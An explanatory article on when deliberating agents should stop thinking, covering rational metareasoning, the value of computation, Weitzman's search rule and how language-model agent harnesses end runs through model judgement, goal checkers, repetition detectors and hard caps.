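# When should an agent stop thinking? Stopping rules for agents that could plan or deliberate without end

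## What is the stopping problem for an agent that could always think more?

An agent facing a choice can usually think a little longer before acting. A chess player can look at one more line of play, and a doctor can order one more test. The extra step takes time or money, but it might improve the choice. The stopping problem is deciding when to quit thinking and act. Economists, statisticians and AI researchers have worked on versions of it since the middle of the twentieth century. The central rule of *rational metareasoning*, one theory that came out of that work, is to continue only while the expected improvement in the final decision outweighs the time or money the next bit of thinking would take.

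Language-model agents have made stopping an everyday engineering problem. In these agents, a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, works through a task by itself, searching files or running code. It can always reason more, repeat a check, try another approach or start a second agent to help. Any such internal step that uses a small amount of resources and may change the final decision is called a *computation*. Because the agent can always do another computation, it needs a rule for when to stop, even if the rule is only to stop when the model judges that the task is finished.

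### How a language-model agent runs

A language model reads and writes text as *tokens*, integers that each stand for a short piece of text, such as a word or part of one. Providers mostly charge by the token, so tokens are a common measure of how much computation an agent has done. The model can only produce tokens. Ordinary software around it, the *harness*, runs commands on the model's behalf, keeps the record of the run and can end it. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The cycle goes like this:

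1. The harness assembles a prompt out of the user's request, some standing instructions, a description of the available tools and the record of everything so far.
2. The model reads the prompt and produces new tokens. These may begin with a stretch of reasoning, and they end either in a request to use a tool (a *tool call*, such as "list the files in this folder") or in a message to the user.
3. If there is a tool call, the harness carries it out and adds the result to the record.
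4. The harness sends the longer prompt back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model replies without a tool call.

The signal for "finished" is therefore a reply with no tool call. Bolin points out that this closing message may be a follow-up question to the user, so it doesn't reliably show that the model considers the task complete.

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a documentation page for developers who build on the company's coding agent Claude Code, follows a small run from start to end. The user asks for a fix to the failing tests in one file. The model first runs the tests and gets three failures. It then reads the file and its tests. Next it edits the file and runs the tests again, and all three pass. Its fourth reply is plain text reporting the fix, and the loop ends. Each of those round trips is a *turn*. (Bolin uses the same word for everything between a user's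 request and the final reply; here it always means one round trip.)

The loop allowed a fifth turn. The model could have run the tests again, looked for the same bug in neighbouring files, or written a new test for a case the old ones missed. Some of that might have been worth the money, though running the same tests on the same code again almost certainly wouldn't have been.

Runs vary widely in length. Anthropic says a question about which files are in a folder takes one or two turns, while a request to restructure a module and update its tests takes dozens of tool calls. Bolin says a single request could take hundreds. Because the harness sends the whole record back on every pass, the total text sent grows with the square of the number of passes. However, reusing work already done on the unchanged start of the prompt makes the computation needed to run the model grow only linearly.

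An agent can keep running even when its full record would no longer fit in the model's *context window*, the maximum number of tokens the model can handle at once. Codex automatically replaces the record with a smaller stand-in once it passes a threshold, and Claude Code summarises older history. In an early version of Codex, the user had to ask for the record to be shortened.

An agent can also delegate work, and Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* explains how Claude Code does this. The main agent, the *orchestrator*, makes a tool call that starts a *subagent*, a separate model run with a task message written by the orchestrator. The subagent normally starts with a fresh context, without the orchestrator's conversation. It goes through its own loop of reasoning and tool calls, perhaps for a long time, and returns only a final report. For the orchestrator, the whole run is a single computation,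 although the run has its own cost.

By default, subagents in Claude Code can start other subagents down to three layers, and at most 20 can run at once. But there is no limit on the total number over a session, so another can start whenever one finishes. Each subagent therefore has its own stopping problem, and the orchestrator must also decide whether to start another subagent.

### Three ways a run can end

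The simplest way for a run to end is for the model to decide it is done and reply without a tool call. In Anthropic's toolkit, this is the only stopping rule unless the developer adds another, because the limits on turns and spending are off by default. Anthropic considers that fine for well-defined tasks but warns that a run can go on for a long time when the request is open-ended, like "improve this codebase". The harness labels a run that ends this way a "success", even if the model has confidently reported a wrong fix, because the label reflects only how the loop ended.

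A harness can instead apply a rule to what it has observed. In Claude Code, the user can set a completion condition, such as all the tests in a folder passing. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* explains that after each turn a second, smaller model reads the condition and the conversation and returns one of three verdicts: met, not yet met, or impossible. If the verdict is "not yet met", the harness starts another turn, with the second model's reason as guidance. Either of the other verdicts ends the effort. The model that did the work therefore doesn't decide when to stop. However, the second model can't run commands or open files, so it depends entirely on what the first one has put into the conversation.

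Other harness rules detect signs of failure. OpenHands, a toolkit for building software agents, has a detector that is on by default and can halt a run when the agent repeats itself. OpenHands' *Agent Stuck Detector* lists several such patterns, including the same action producing the same result four times, the same action ending in an error three times, and two actions alternating for six cycles. Claude Code has a cruder check. If the model keeps answering the goal checker for several turns without using any tool, the harness breaks the loop and returns control to the user.

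These rules are useful, but they address only part of the problem. A repetition detector catches runs whose next step is very likely worthless, but it misses an agent that makes a new but pointless edit every turn. The goal checker ends a run when it meets a condition the user set beforehand, without estimating whether the last missing piece is worth ten more dollars or whether one quick check beyond the condition would have caught a serious bug.

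The last way is a *hard cap*, a fixed limit on turns, tokens, time or money that ends the run regardless of progress. In Claude Code, a spending cap includes what the subagents spend. When the total reaches the cap, the harness starts no new subagents and stops those still running in the background. Harnesses generally report such endings separately. For example, Strands Agents, another toolkit, distinguishes between runs that used up their turns, runs that used up their tokens and runs that somebody cancelled. A turn limit written into a Claude Code goal, such as "or stop after 20 turns", belongs to the previous group, because the second model judges it from the conversation like any other part of the condition.

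### Why a cap alone is crude

Suppose a team caps every task at 30 turns. One person asks which files are in a folder, which takes two turns. If the model then starts reading the files instead of stopping, it can waste 28 more turns before the cap ends the run. Another person asks for a restructuring that needs 40 turns, and the cap ends that run at 30. The team has paid for three quarters of the work but gets only half-changed code and no final report, because Claude Code returns a final text only when the model ends the run itself.

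Raising the cap to 50 lets the restructuring finish, but the agent could then waste another 20 turns on the file question. Lowering it to five limits that waste but cuts off the restructuring. Even the small test-fixing run fails if the cap is slightly too low. Anthropic notes that a limit of two turns would have stopped it after the diagnosis, just before the edit.

Setting a different cap for each task helps when the tasks are familiar. But people often don't know how hard a bug is until they, or the agent, have spent some time on it, and by then the cap is already in place. A cap also stops a run that is one turn from finishing just as it stops one that has been stuck since turn six. It is still worth having because it limits the loss, and Anthropic recommends a spending limit as a default for agents in production. A developer can resume a capped run with a higher limit, but deciding whether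 that is worthwhile is the stopping problem again.

### Object level, metalevel and budgets

The theory separates decisions about the task itself, the *object level*, from decisions about which computation to do next and when to stop, the *metalevel*. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, explain the difference with a program that plays a board game. Choosing a move is an object-level decision, and choosing which possible continuations to explore before moving is a metalevel one. For the agent with the failing tests, repairing the file is the object level, and deciding whether to read another file, run the tests again, start a subagent or stop is the metalevel.

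In a game program the two levels are easy to keep apart, because exploring a continuation doesn't change the board. They are harder to separate in a language-model agent, because the same stream of tokens does the work and determines whether to continue, and many of the steps change something real. Editing a file, for example, partly tests an idea and partly carries it out. A bad edit can make the code worse, so an extra step may do harm beyond the resources it uses.

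At the metalevel, a *stopping rule* differs from a budget. Let c be the amount that each unit of computation subtracts from the value of the final decision. An agent that does N units of computation before making a decision worth V ends up with V − cN. A budget sets the maximum N, while a stopping rule determines N along the way by mapping what the agent has observed so far to "continue" or "act". With a good rule, the agent often stops far below its budget because it has already found out what it needed. In the framework of Hay and colleagues, a budget or deadline is an optional external constraint. The agent would have a reason to stop without one, since each unit of computation reduces its net value by c.

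An agent can have a sophisticated method for choosing what to think about and still have no rule for when to stop. Many Go programs chose which line of play to simulate next with an algorithm called UCT, which is based on the mathematics of a gambler choosing among slot machines. The gambler in that theory plays forever and decides only which machine to play next. Hay and colleagues observe that such methods include no rule for stopping, so a program that uses one needs a time limit or some other rule to make it move. The effort setting in Anthropic's toolkit has a similar limitation. Its five levels, from "low" to "max", control how much reasoning the model does in each response, but the developer picks the level before the run, and it doesn't determine how many responses there will be.

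### Where the idea came from

The economist Herbert Simon gave the best-known early answer in the 1950s. Perfect rationality, as economists define it, demands more information and computing power than any real agent has. Doyle, an AI researcher writing in 1992, traces this objection to a 1955 paper by Simon. Simon's alternative was *satisficing*: set a standard for what would be acceptable and take the first option that meets it. Someone looking for a hotel room might set a maximum price and distance and book the first room that satisfies both. A completion condition for a coding agent is also a satisficing rule. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* recommends such conditions because the model then doesn't have to work out for itself what is "good enough". In both cases, someone has to choose the standard, and a badly chosen one ends the search too early or never.

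Ronald Howard's information value theory, from 1966, supplied the missing comparison by asking what a piece of information is worth to a decision maker who hasn't seen it yet. Its value is how much better that person can expect to decide with it than without it. By this measure, a medical test that couldn't change the treatment is worth nothing, however accurate it is. In 1968, James Matheson extended this idea from information to thinking. A calculation also tells the decision maker something new, so one can estimate its value in advance and compare that with its cost. Matheson worked this through for several methods of analysis, using the example of a firm preparing a bid.

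The statistician I. J. Good independently proposed using the idea to control search in chess, also in 1968. Good called the ideal *Type II rationality*, which means maximising expected utility while taking into account the time and other resources that thinking uses, whereas Type I rationality ignores them. Sources disagree about when Good defined the term. Hay and colleagues place the definition after the chess paper, while *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) credits it to a 1952 paper.

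Horvitz and colleagues were among the researchers who brought the idea into AI in the 1980s. Their main example is a 75-year-old woman in intensive care who suddenly has trouble breathing. She may be in respiratory failure and need a mechanical ventilator quickly, or she may have something milder, in which case the ventilator could mean a long hospital stay and a high risk of pneumonia. Ventilation is the better choice if the probability of respiratory failure is above some threshold. A computer can estimate that probability more and more precisely from her symptoms, but if she is in failure, the treatment helps less the longer it is delayed. The program therefore has to weigh the expected benefit of a better estimate against the expected harm of waiting for it.

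Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the general theory in a series of papers and a book between 1988 and 1991. They treated computations as actions that take time but can improve the final choice, with the agent repeatedly deciding which to perform. They explicitly modelled what each computation was likely to reveal, and tried the method on a program for the board game Othello, with encouraging results. A summary of the book on the website CogSci Summaries also records the objection that Good's ideal, Type II rationality, is unrealistic too, because it requires the agent to manage its deliberation perfectly. *Bounded optimality* is a more modest standard that requires only the best behaviour the agent's actual design and hardware allow.

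Othello suited this theory because the computations are all of one type, the program can estimate in numbers how good a move is, and the builders can measure how much a bit more search tends to help. A coding agent at turn 30 has a half-finished restructuring and a bill in dollars, but no ready figure for how much turn 31 would improve the result. Any estimate would have to come from the same model whose judgment about being finished is in doubt. Whether the theory can still give present agents working stopping rules and budgets, including rules for when to start another subagent, depends on estimating the value of the next computation well enough to act on it, without using more resources than the estimate saves.

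## How does the value of computation tell an agent when to stop?

Suppose an agent has to choose between two ways of doing a job. The familiar way is worth 0.5, while a new method is worth 1 if it works and 0 if it fails. The agent doesn't know how often the new method works, so it considers every success rate between 0 and 1 equally likely. Before choosing, it can simulate the new method as often as it likes, but each simulation subtracts c from its final payoff.

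Without a simulation, the agent expects 1/2 from either method, because the new method's possible success rates average 1/2. One simulation has a 1/2 chance of succeeding. A success would raise the new method's expected success rate to 2/3, so the agent would choose it. A failure would lower that rate to 1/3, so the agent would choose the familiar method and expect 1/2. The average of 2/3 and 1/2 is 7/12, which is 1/12 more than the agent expects without the simulation. This expected improvement in the final decision is the *value of computation*, or VOC. Subtracting the simulation's cost, c, gives the *net* value, 1/12 − c, so the simulation is worth running if c is less than 1/12.

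The agent gains only when the simulation succeeds. After a failure, it takes the familiar method, which is worth 0.5 and was available without the simulation. If no result could change the agent's choice, the simulation would be worth nothing, like a medical test that can't change the treatment.

### The metalevel decision process

Hay and colleagues treat this example as a small case of a *metalevel decision process*, a general model of an agent that decides what to compute and when to stop. It works like this:

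- The *state* is the list of results the agent has seen so far. In the example, only the numbers of successes and failures matter. After s successes and f failures, the expected success rate is (s + 1)/(s + f + 2).
- In each state, the agent can do one of the available computations or stop.
- A computation costs c and adds its result to the list. The agent doesn't know the result beforehand, but its current beliefs give each possible result a probability.
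- Stopping ends the process and pays the expected value of whichever option looks best at that point.

Let h be the results so far and B(h) the expected value of the best option given those results. Let W(h) be the most the agent can expect from that point on, after paying for any further computations. Then:

W(h) = the larger of B(h) and the best available E[W(h′)] − c

Here h′ is the list with one more result added, E is the average over the possible results, and "best available" means the agent picks the computation with the highest figure. This is a *Bellman equation*, which defines the value of a situation in terms of the values of the situations that can follow it. If the agent can run at most 20 simulations, one can solve the equation backwards. After the twentieth simulation the agent has to stop, so W equals B. From this one can calculate the value of continuing after the nineteenth,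 then after the eighteenth, and so on back to the start.

The net VOC of a computation is the value of doing it and then continuing as well as possible, minus the value of stopping now:

net VOC = E[W(h′)] − c − B(h)

The agent should stop exactly when no available computation has a positive net VOC. A computation's net VOC includes the net benefit of any later computations it makes worthwhile.

The equation is usually too hard to solve. *Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) notes that solving it is generally as difficult as the original search problem, so an agent that tried would spend more effort deciding what to think about than thinking. The equation also requires a probability for every possible result of a computation the agent hasn't done yet. These probabilities are easy to assign for a simulation that either succeeds or fails, but much harder for reading another file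 to see whether it explains a bug.

Another condition is that computations affect the outcome only through the final decision and their cost. Tuisov explicitly excludes procedures in which an intermediate step changes the outside world. That rules out many of a coding agent's steps, such as file edits.

### Budgets, prices and proofs

The process above puts a price on each computation, but Tuisov also describes two other objectives, and each leads to a different stopping condition.

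An agent with a fixed budget tries to make the best decision it can without exceeding a set limit. Computation within that limit carries no penalty. If the agent in the example had a budget of ten simulations, it would have no reason to stop after three unless the remaining seven couldn't change its choice. A hard cap on a coding agent works the same way. If the agent's only aim is the best result within 30 turns, it gains nothing by skipping turn 30, even though the user pays for that turn.

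Priced computation is the only one of the three objectives that weighs the gain from thinking against its cost.

The remaining objective is to find an answer that is certainly right with as little computation as possible. A*, an algorithm for finding the shortest route, has this objective. It keeps a lower limit on the length of every route it hasn't finished exploring, and stops once the best complete route is no longer than any of those limits. It can't stop earlier just because a better route is very unlikely. A coding agent that must continue until all the tests pass has a similar objective, although passing tests rarely prove that the code is correct.

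Tuisov points out that when computations have different prices, ranking them by value per dollar isn't optimal in general. Suppose one check is worth 0.03 and costs 0.01, while another is worth 0.10 and costs 0.05. The first returns three times its cost and the second only twice. But if the agent has time for just one, the second gives a larger net gain, 0.05 instead of 0.02.

### The one-step rule

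The full VOC is hard to compute, so researchers usually approximate it by valuing each computation as if it were the last one allowed. The value is then E[B(h′)] − B(h), and the agent continues while this exceeds c for at least one computation. This is called the *myopic*, or one-step, rule. The 1/12 above is a one-step value.

Russell and Wefald built the Othello program in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* on this assumption. They showed that the assumption doesn't hold in general, but their program still soundly beat one that used alpha-beta search, a standard method for board games. Both programs used the same formula to evaluate positions, but theirs examined significantly fewer of them.

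*Reasoning models*, language models that produce a long stretch of reasoning before answering, can in principle use the same rule. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) defines the value of another unit of a model's reasoning as the expected gain from that unit minus its cost. It proposes measuring the gain by giving a model the same question with randomly assigned reasoning budgets and seeing how its chance of a correct answer changes. If 1,000 more tokens raised that chance from 70% to 72%, and a correct answer were worth a dollar, the gain would be two cents. But this is an average over runs, and a stopping rule should treat a run that already has the right answer differently from one that is a step away from finding it.

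In the simulation example, the one-step rule fails almost immediately. These are the values at the start and after the first few results:

| Results so far | Expected success rate | Value of the best option | One-step VOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/12 (about 0.083) |
| One success | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| One failure | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0 |
| One success and one failure | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.05 |

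After one failure, the agent prefers the familiar method. If the next simulation succeeds, the new method's expected success rate rises from 1/3 to 1/2, which only matches the familiar method. If it fails, the new method looks even worse. Neither result makes the agent better off if it has to choose right after the simulation, so the one-step value is zero. Under this rule, the agent therefore stops, however little computation the simulation takes.

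Looking two steps ahead gives a different answer. The second simulation succeeds with probability 1/3. If it does, the agent can run a third, which succeeds with probability 1/2. Success there would raise the new method's expected success rate to 3/5, so the agent would switch to it and gain 0.1. The chance of both successes is 1/6, so the plan's expected gain is 1/6 × 0.1, or about 0.0167. The agent always runs the second simulation but needs the third only a third of the time, so the expected cost is 4c/3. At c = 0.001 that is about 0.0013, less than a tenth of the gain, so stopping after the first failure is a mistake.

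The rule also stops after a first success, and by symmetry it loses the same amount. It therefore runs only one simulation for any c below 1/12, and at c = 0.001 it averages about 0.582. An agent that looked two steps ahead after that first simulation would average about 0.598, and one that knew the true success rate from the start would average 0.625.

Human researchers can face the same problem. One experiment often can't overturn a well-supported view, but two or three might. If researchers judge each experiment on its own, each looks pointless, so they don't run any of them.

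Hay and colleagues prove that whenever an agent following the one-step rule would continue, an agent following the optimal policy would too. If a computation would be worth doing as the last one, the freedom to do more afterwards can't make it less worthwhile. So a designer can trust the rule's decisions to continue, but not necessarily its decisions to stop.

Their other result shows that some of those stops are optimal. Stopping now is optimal if the one-step rule would stop in the current state and in every state the agent could still reach. For example, suppose c is 0.06 instead of 0.001. The first simulation is still worth running. After that, another simulation is never worth more than 0.05, whatever results the agent sees, so it should stop after the first. At c = 0.001 this guarantee doesn't apply, because one success and one failure would bring the agent to a state where another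 simulation is worth 0.05, which is fifty times c.

According to *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017), the one-step rule is optimal when computation has diminishing returns, meaning that each computation improves the decision less than the one before. Otherwise, the rule stops too soon.

### Looking further ahead, one option at a time

Hay and colleagues proposed the *blinkered* rule as an improvement. It can look any number of steps ahead but considers only one option at a time. For each option, the agent calculates how much it could gain by simulating that option as often as it liked, while treating the best of the others as having a fixed, known value. It simulates the most promising option once, then repeats the calculation. It stops when no option offers a positive net gain.

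The blinkered rule requires each computation to tell the agent about only one option. The agent can then solve a separate small problem for each option instead of one enormous problem covering every combination of results. The rule is optimal when only one option is unknown, as in the running example.

In 2012, Hay and colleagues tested the blinkered rule against others on problems with 25 unknown options, using a wide range of penalties per simulation. They scored each rule by how far its choice fell short of the best option, plus the total penalty for its simulations. The blinkered rule did significantly better than all the others. The one-step rule stopped improving as the penalty per simulation shrank, because it soon reached a point where no single simulation could change its choice.

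Callaway and colleagues later compared several rules on smaller versions of the same problem, with two to five options and at most 24 simulations, each of which subtracted between 0.0001 and 0.1 from the agent's score. On average, the optimal policy scored 0.6596 after these deductions, the blinkered rule 0.6559 and the one-step rule 0.60. Always using every simulation scored only 0.20. In this test, thinking too much lowered the score far more than thinking too little, but that depends on the size of the deduction. At 0.1 each, 24 simulations subtract more than any option could be worth. At 0.0003 or less, always using every simulation did about as well as the rule Callaway and colleagues had developed.

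That rule relies on the fact that the value of thinking further usually lies between the one-step value and the value of knowing everything, which are 1/12 and 1/8 in the example. Callaway and colleagues had a computer learn from practice problems how much weight to give each of these values and the cost of computation. The resulting rule scored 0.6535, close to the blinkered rule. It also worked for planning several moves ahead, where the original blinkered rule doesn't apply because one computation can affect the value of many plans.

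In a simpler problem, predicting a yes-or-no outcome, the weights that best matched the true VOC depended on the penalty for each computation. The one-step value was enough by itself when the penalty was 0.1, but the value of knowing everything mattered more when it was 0.001. The one-step rule is therefore most likely to mislead an agent when the penalty is small relative to what is at stake. This is common for coding agents, which may use a few cents' worth of tokens per turn on a bug that would be expensive to miss.

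The rule itself also has to take little computation. Callaway and colleagues imagined an emergency manager who has 24 hours to decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado, and can run detailed weather simulations. Their program chose each simulation in one to three milliseconds, which was negligible next to the 15 minutes to 16 hours that a simulation took. It led to better evacuation decisions than dividing the simulations equally between the cities. But a language-model agent that asked a second model to estimate the value of each turn might use nearly as much computation on the estimate as on the turn.

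### Why bandit rules don't stop

UCT, the slot-machine method that many Go programs used, belongs to a family called *bandit* rules. The formula behind it, UCB1, shows why these rules never stop. Each option's score is its average result so far plus a bonus, which shrinks as the agent tries that option more and grows slowly with the total number of trials. The agent always tries the option with the highest score next. There is always such an option, and the formula doesn't include the computation a trial takes, so nothing in the rule makes the agent stop.

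This makes sense for a gambler, because every play is a real bet and there is no later decision to prepare for. A simulation earns no reward itself. It is useful only because the agent will eventually stop simulating and act.

For the same reason, bandit rules choose the wrong things to simulate. A gambler avoids a machine that seems poor, since playing it loses money. But simulating a poor-looking option takes no more computation than simulating a good one, and might show that the agent underestimated it. Hay and colleagues found that even with a good stopping rule added, UCB1 still didn't choose its simulations well.

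Hay and colleagues also tried the idea in Go on a small 9×9 board. They modified an existing program to estimate, while choosing a move, an upper limit on what another simulated game could be worth. If that limit fell below a threshold, which they had to find by trying different values, the program moved at once and saved its unused simulations for later moves. Using a simulation now meant not having it for a harder position later. The modified program won up to 64% of its games against the version that used UCT, with both sides allowed 10,000 simulated games per move. The advantage was smaller with very few simulations per move, when stopping early led to bad moves, and with very many, when the saved simulations added little.

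### Information gain is not decision value

Another possible rule is to continue while the agent is still learning something, usually measured by *information gain*, the expected reduction in uncertainty. Tuisov shows that information gain equals the one-step VOC in one special case, when the agent's final task is to state probabilities and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth. In most other tasks, the two can differ greatly.

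Suppose an agent about to reorganise a customer database has two uncertainties and can check only one. The user is equally likely to prefer either of two date formats, and a wrong guess would mean a loss of 0.01. There is also a 10% chance that the database contains unusual records needing special treatment, and a wrong guess about that would mean a loss of 1. Checking the date format gains one bit of information, while checking the records gains only about 0.47 bits, because the agent is already fairly sure of the answer. But the format check prevents an average loss of 0.005, while the records check prevents an average loss of 0.1, twenty times as much. With more extreme numbers, the more informative check can be worth an arbitrarily small fraction of the other.

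In the simulation example, an agent that has seen one failure would still learn more about the new method's success rate from a second simulation, even though that simulation's one-step value is zero. An agent that stopped only when it had nothing left to learn could keep simulating long after its choice was settled.

A small information gain is more useful as a signal. Tuisov proves that the one-step VOC can't exceed L√(I/2), where L is the largest possible loss and I is the information gained, measured in nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats). If L is 1 and a check would yield 0.0002 nats, the check by itself is worth at most 0.01. An agent with a good estimate of I could use this bound to rule out computations that would yield almost no information, such as rerunning a test on unchanged code. Like the one-step rule, though, the bound leaves out what a computation might make possible later.

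### Weitzman's rule for searching among options

In some searches, a simple stopping rule is exactly optimal. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) describes a set of closed boxes, each containing a reward of unknown size. Opening a box costs money and reveals its reward. The searcher knows the probabilities of each box's possible rewards, can stop at any time, and keeps the best reward found.

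Weitzman gave each box a *reservation value*, z. It is the reward the searcher would need to have in hand already for opening that box to be just barely worthwhile. If X is the unknown reward and c is the cost of opening the box, z solves

E[max(X − z, 0)] = c

The left side is the expected amount by which the new reward would exceed z. The optimal policy is to open the boxes from highest to lowest reservation value and stop when the best reward found exceeds the reservation value of every box still closed.

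The best box to open first can be the one that costs more and is worth less on average. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (Beyhaghi and Cai, 2023) gives a version of Weitzman's example. Box A costs 15 to open and contains 55 or 100 with equal probability. Box B costs 20 and contains 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. A is cheaper and better on average, but its reservation value is only 70, while B's is 140. Opening B first gives 78 on average after costs, because the searcher can stop without paying for A if B contains 240. Opening A first gives only 75, because B is still worth opening even after finding 100 in A.

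When all the boxes are alike, the rule reduces to a single threshold. Suppose each reward is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 and opening a box costs 0.02. The expected gain over z is (1 − z)²/2, and setting this equal to 0.02 gives z = 0.8. The searcher keeps opening boxes until one contains more than 0.8. Each box has a one in five chance of that, so the search takes five boxes on average. The final reward averages 0.9 and the total cost averages 0.1, so the average net reward is 0.8.

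A searcher who had to choose the number of boxes in advance would do worse. The best fixed number is six, which leaves about 0.74 after costs. The searcher would open all six even if the first were excellent, and would stop after six even if all of them were poor.

The reservation value is based on only one step, the gain from opening one box and then stopping. One step is enough in this problem because a box reveals everything at once, so the searcher never needs to open two boxes to get the benefit of one. The best reward found also can only go up, so once opening another box isn't worthwhile, it never will be again. Hay and colleagues proved that the one-step rule can safely stop under this same condition.

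If an option pays R when it succeeds and nothing when it fails, z equals R − c/p, where p is the chance of success. Suppose fixing a bug is worth $10, each attempt costs $1 and works with probability 0.2, and tests reliably show whether it worked. Then z is $5, and under the rule the agent should keep trying until it succeeds, even after 30 failures. This is correct in Weitzman's model because the searcher knows the probabilities from the start and a failure reveals nothing about the other boxes.

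A real agent should take 30 failures as evidence that it can't fix the bug. If it began with no idea of p, as in the simulation example, its expected chance of success after n failures is 1/(n + 2), so the next attempt is worth $10/(n + 2). After eight failures, that value is $1, which no longer exceeds the cost. Further failures can only lower it, so the agent should stop there. When to stop therefore depends on both the stopping formula and how the agent learns from its failures.

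Weitzman warned that the rule "does not readily generalize". It doesn't cover abandoning a project halfway, exploring several options in parallel or learning about one option from another, all of which are routine for agents with subagents. Beyhaghi and Kleinberg (2019), in *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection*, point out that the rule also depends on the searcher having to open a box before taking it. But a firm may be able to hire someone without an interview, and a coding agent can submit a fix without testing it.

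An example from Hay and colleagues shows that being able to take an option unchecked can change which option an agent should check first. One option is worth −1.5 or 1.5 and another is worth 0.25 or 1.75, with both values equally likely in each case. A third option has a known value, and checking either of the uncertain ones costs 0.2. Weitzman's formula gives the second option a higher reservation value than the first, 1.35 against 1.1, so a searcher who must check an option before taking it would always check the second one first. But if the agent can take an option unchecked and the known option is worth 0, it does better to check the first one, because the second is a good enough choice without a check. If the known option is worth 1, it does better to check the second one first. No fixed score for each option can produce both orders. Beyhaghi and Cai report that finding the exact optimum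 in such problems is NP-hard, so no known method can solve large cases efficiently. Fast methods can still get as close to the optimum as desired.

### Using Weitzman's rule when the probabilities are unknown

*Best-of-N* sampling is a common way to get a better answer from a language model. It generates N answers, scores each one and keeps the best. The scores usually come from a *reward model*, which researchers train to predict which answers people will prefer. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, treat each answer as a box to open. They don't know the distribution of scores for a new prompt, so their program estimates it as it generates answers. After a minimum number of answers, it fits a curve to the better half of the scores and deliberately estimates z high, so that a few unlucky early answers are less likely to make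 it stop too soon. It stops when the best answer's value reaches that estimate.

The experiments used 200 prompts, four small language models and two reward models. When the target quality was fairly high, the program needed 15% to 35% fewer answers than best-of-N to reach it, with the largest reductions at the highest targets. The extra calculation took almost no time compared with generating an answer. This is a success for Weitzman's rule with language models, but under favourable conditions. The answers are independent, each takes about the same amount of computation, and a quality score is available immediately. The program also looks only for answers that the reward model scores highly, so any errors in the scores carry over to its choices.

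*Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2025) applies the rule to options that aren't independent. Bayesian optimisation tunes something that is slow or expensive to test, such as the settings of a machine-learning system. A statistical model predicts how well each untested setting might perform, and every test improves the predictions for similar settings. Under the paper's rule, testing stops when no untested setting has an expected improvement greater than the cost of testing it. To compare the two, the user has to decide how much improvement would justify a given cost. For example, someone willing to spend 1,000 seconds to gain 0.01 in accuracy values each second at 0.00001 in accuracy.

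Because the settings aren't independent, Weitzman's proof that the rule is optimal no longer applies. Xie and colleagues prove the weaker result that, on average and if the statistical model is right, following the rule is no worse than stopping after the first test. In their experiments, many existing rules did worse than stopping after the first test when tests were expensive. Xie and colleagues also had to keep the program from stopping during the first 20 tests, when its predictions were still unstable.

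On tuning problems from 35 datasets, their rule was among the best three of seven on 21 to 28 datasets, depending on the penalty for testing and on how the program chose its tests. In another benchmark with three datasets, it was competitive on one. On the other two, the program did better when it stopped after five tests in a row without a new best result, a rule that needs neither predictions nor a penalty for testing.

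## Could a rational agent deliberate forever?

If an agent pays a fixed price for every computation, and there is a limit to how good its final decision can be, then the optimal policy eventually stops. Hay and colleagues prove this and show how long it can take on average:

expected number of computations ≤ (value of perfect information) / c

The *value of perfect information* is how much better the agent would expect to do if it knew what every option was worth before choosing. The agent could always stop at once, so the optimal policy must do at least as well on average as stopping at once. Its final decision can't be better, on average, than one made with perfect information. The utility it expects to give up for computation therefore can't exceed the value of perfect information, and dividing that value by c gives an upper limit on the expected number of computations.

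In the simulation example, knowing the new method's true success rate is worth 1/8, so at c = 0.001 the optimal policy runs at most 125 simulations on average. A policy that ran infinitely many on average would have an expected utility of negative infinity, whatever it decided, so the optimal policy stops with probability one.

In this example, every run also has a limit. Hay and colleagues show that the optimal policy never runs more than 0.25/c − 3 simulations, which is 247 at c = 0.001, because each new result moves the estimated success rate less than the one before. After n simulations, the one-step value of another is at most 0.25/(n + 3). At n = 247 this bound equals c, and it keeps falling as n grows, whatever the results. The one-step rule would then stop in every state the agent could still reach, which makes stopping optimal.

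The limit is lower when the familiar method is very good or very bad. If the method is worth λ, the 0.25 becomes λ(1 − λ), so at λ = 0.9 the agent never runs more than 87 simulations.

### Why one run can still go on and on

Deliberation can be limited on average without being limited in every run. Hay and colleagues show this with an example inspired by the statistician Abraham Wald's 1945 work on sequential tests, which choose between two hypotheses by taking one observation at a time. The familiar method is again worth 0.5, but now the agent knows that the new method's success rate is either 1/3 or 2/3, with equal probability. Each success doubles the odds in favour of 2/3, and each failure halves them. A success and a failure cancel out, so the odds depend only on the difference between the number of successes and the number of failures.

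If c is 0.005, the optimal policy is to simulate until either successes or failures lead by two. If successes lead by two, the rate is 2/3 with probability 4/5, so the new method is worth 0.6 on average and the agent chooses it. If failures lead by two, the agent chooses the familiar method.

The first simulation always puts one side ahead by one. The second either extends that lead, which ends the run, with probability 5/9, or restores the tie, with probability 4/9. Whether the true rate is 1/3 or 2/3, the chance of one success and one failure, in either order, is 2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. Hay and colleagues mistakenly print 1/3 for the chance of returning to a tie.

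After a tie, the agent is in the same position as when it began, so if it was right to start simulating, it is right to continue, however many simulations it has already run. The average run takes only 3.6 simulations, but about one run in 58 is still going after ten, and about one in 3,300 after 20. A run can be arbitrarily long, although the probability that it never ends is zero.

An optimal agent can lose more utility by deliberating than the decision was worth. In this example, knowing the true rate would add 1/12, or about 0.083, to expected utility, while running 17 simulations subtracts 0.085. Roughly one run in 650 lasts longer than 17 simulations. Continuing is still optimal in those runs, because stopping wouldn't recover the utility already lost and the next simulation has a positive net value.

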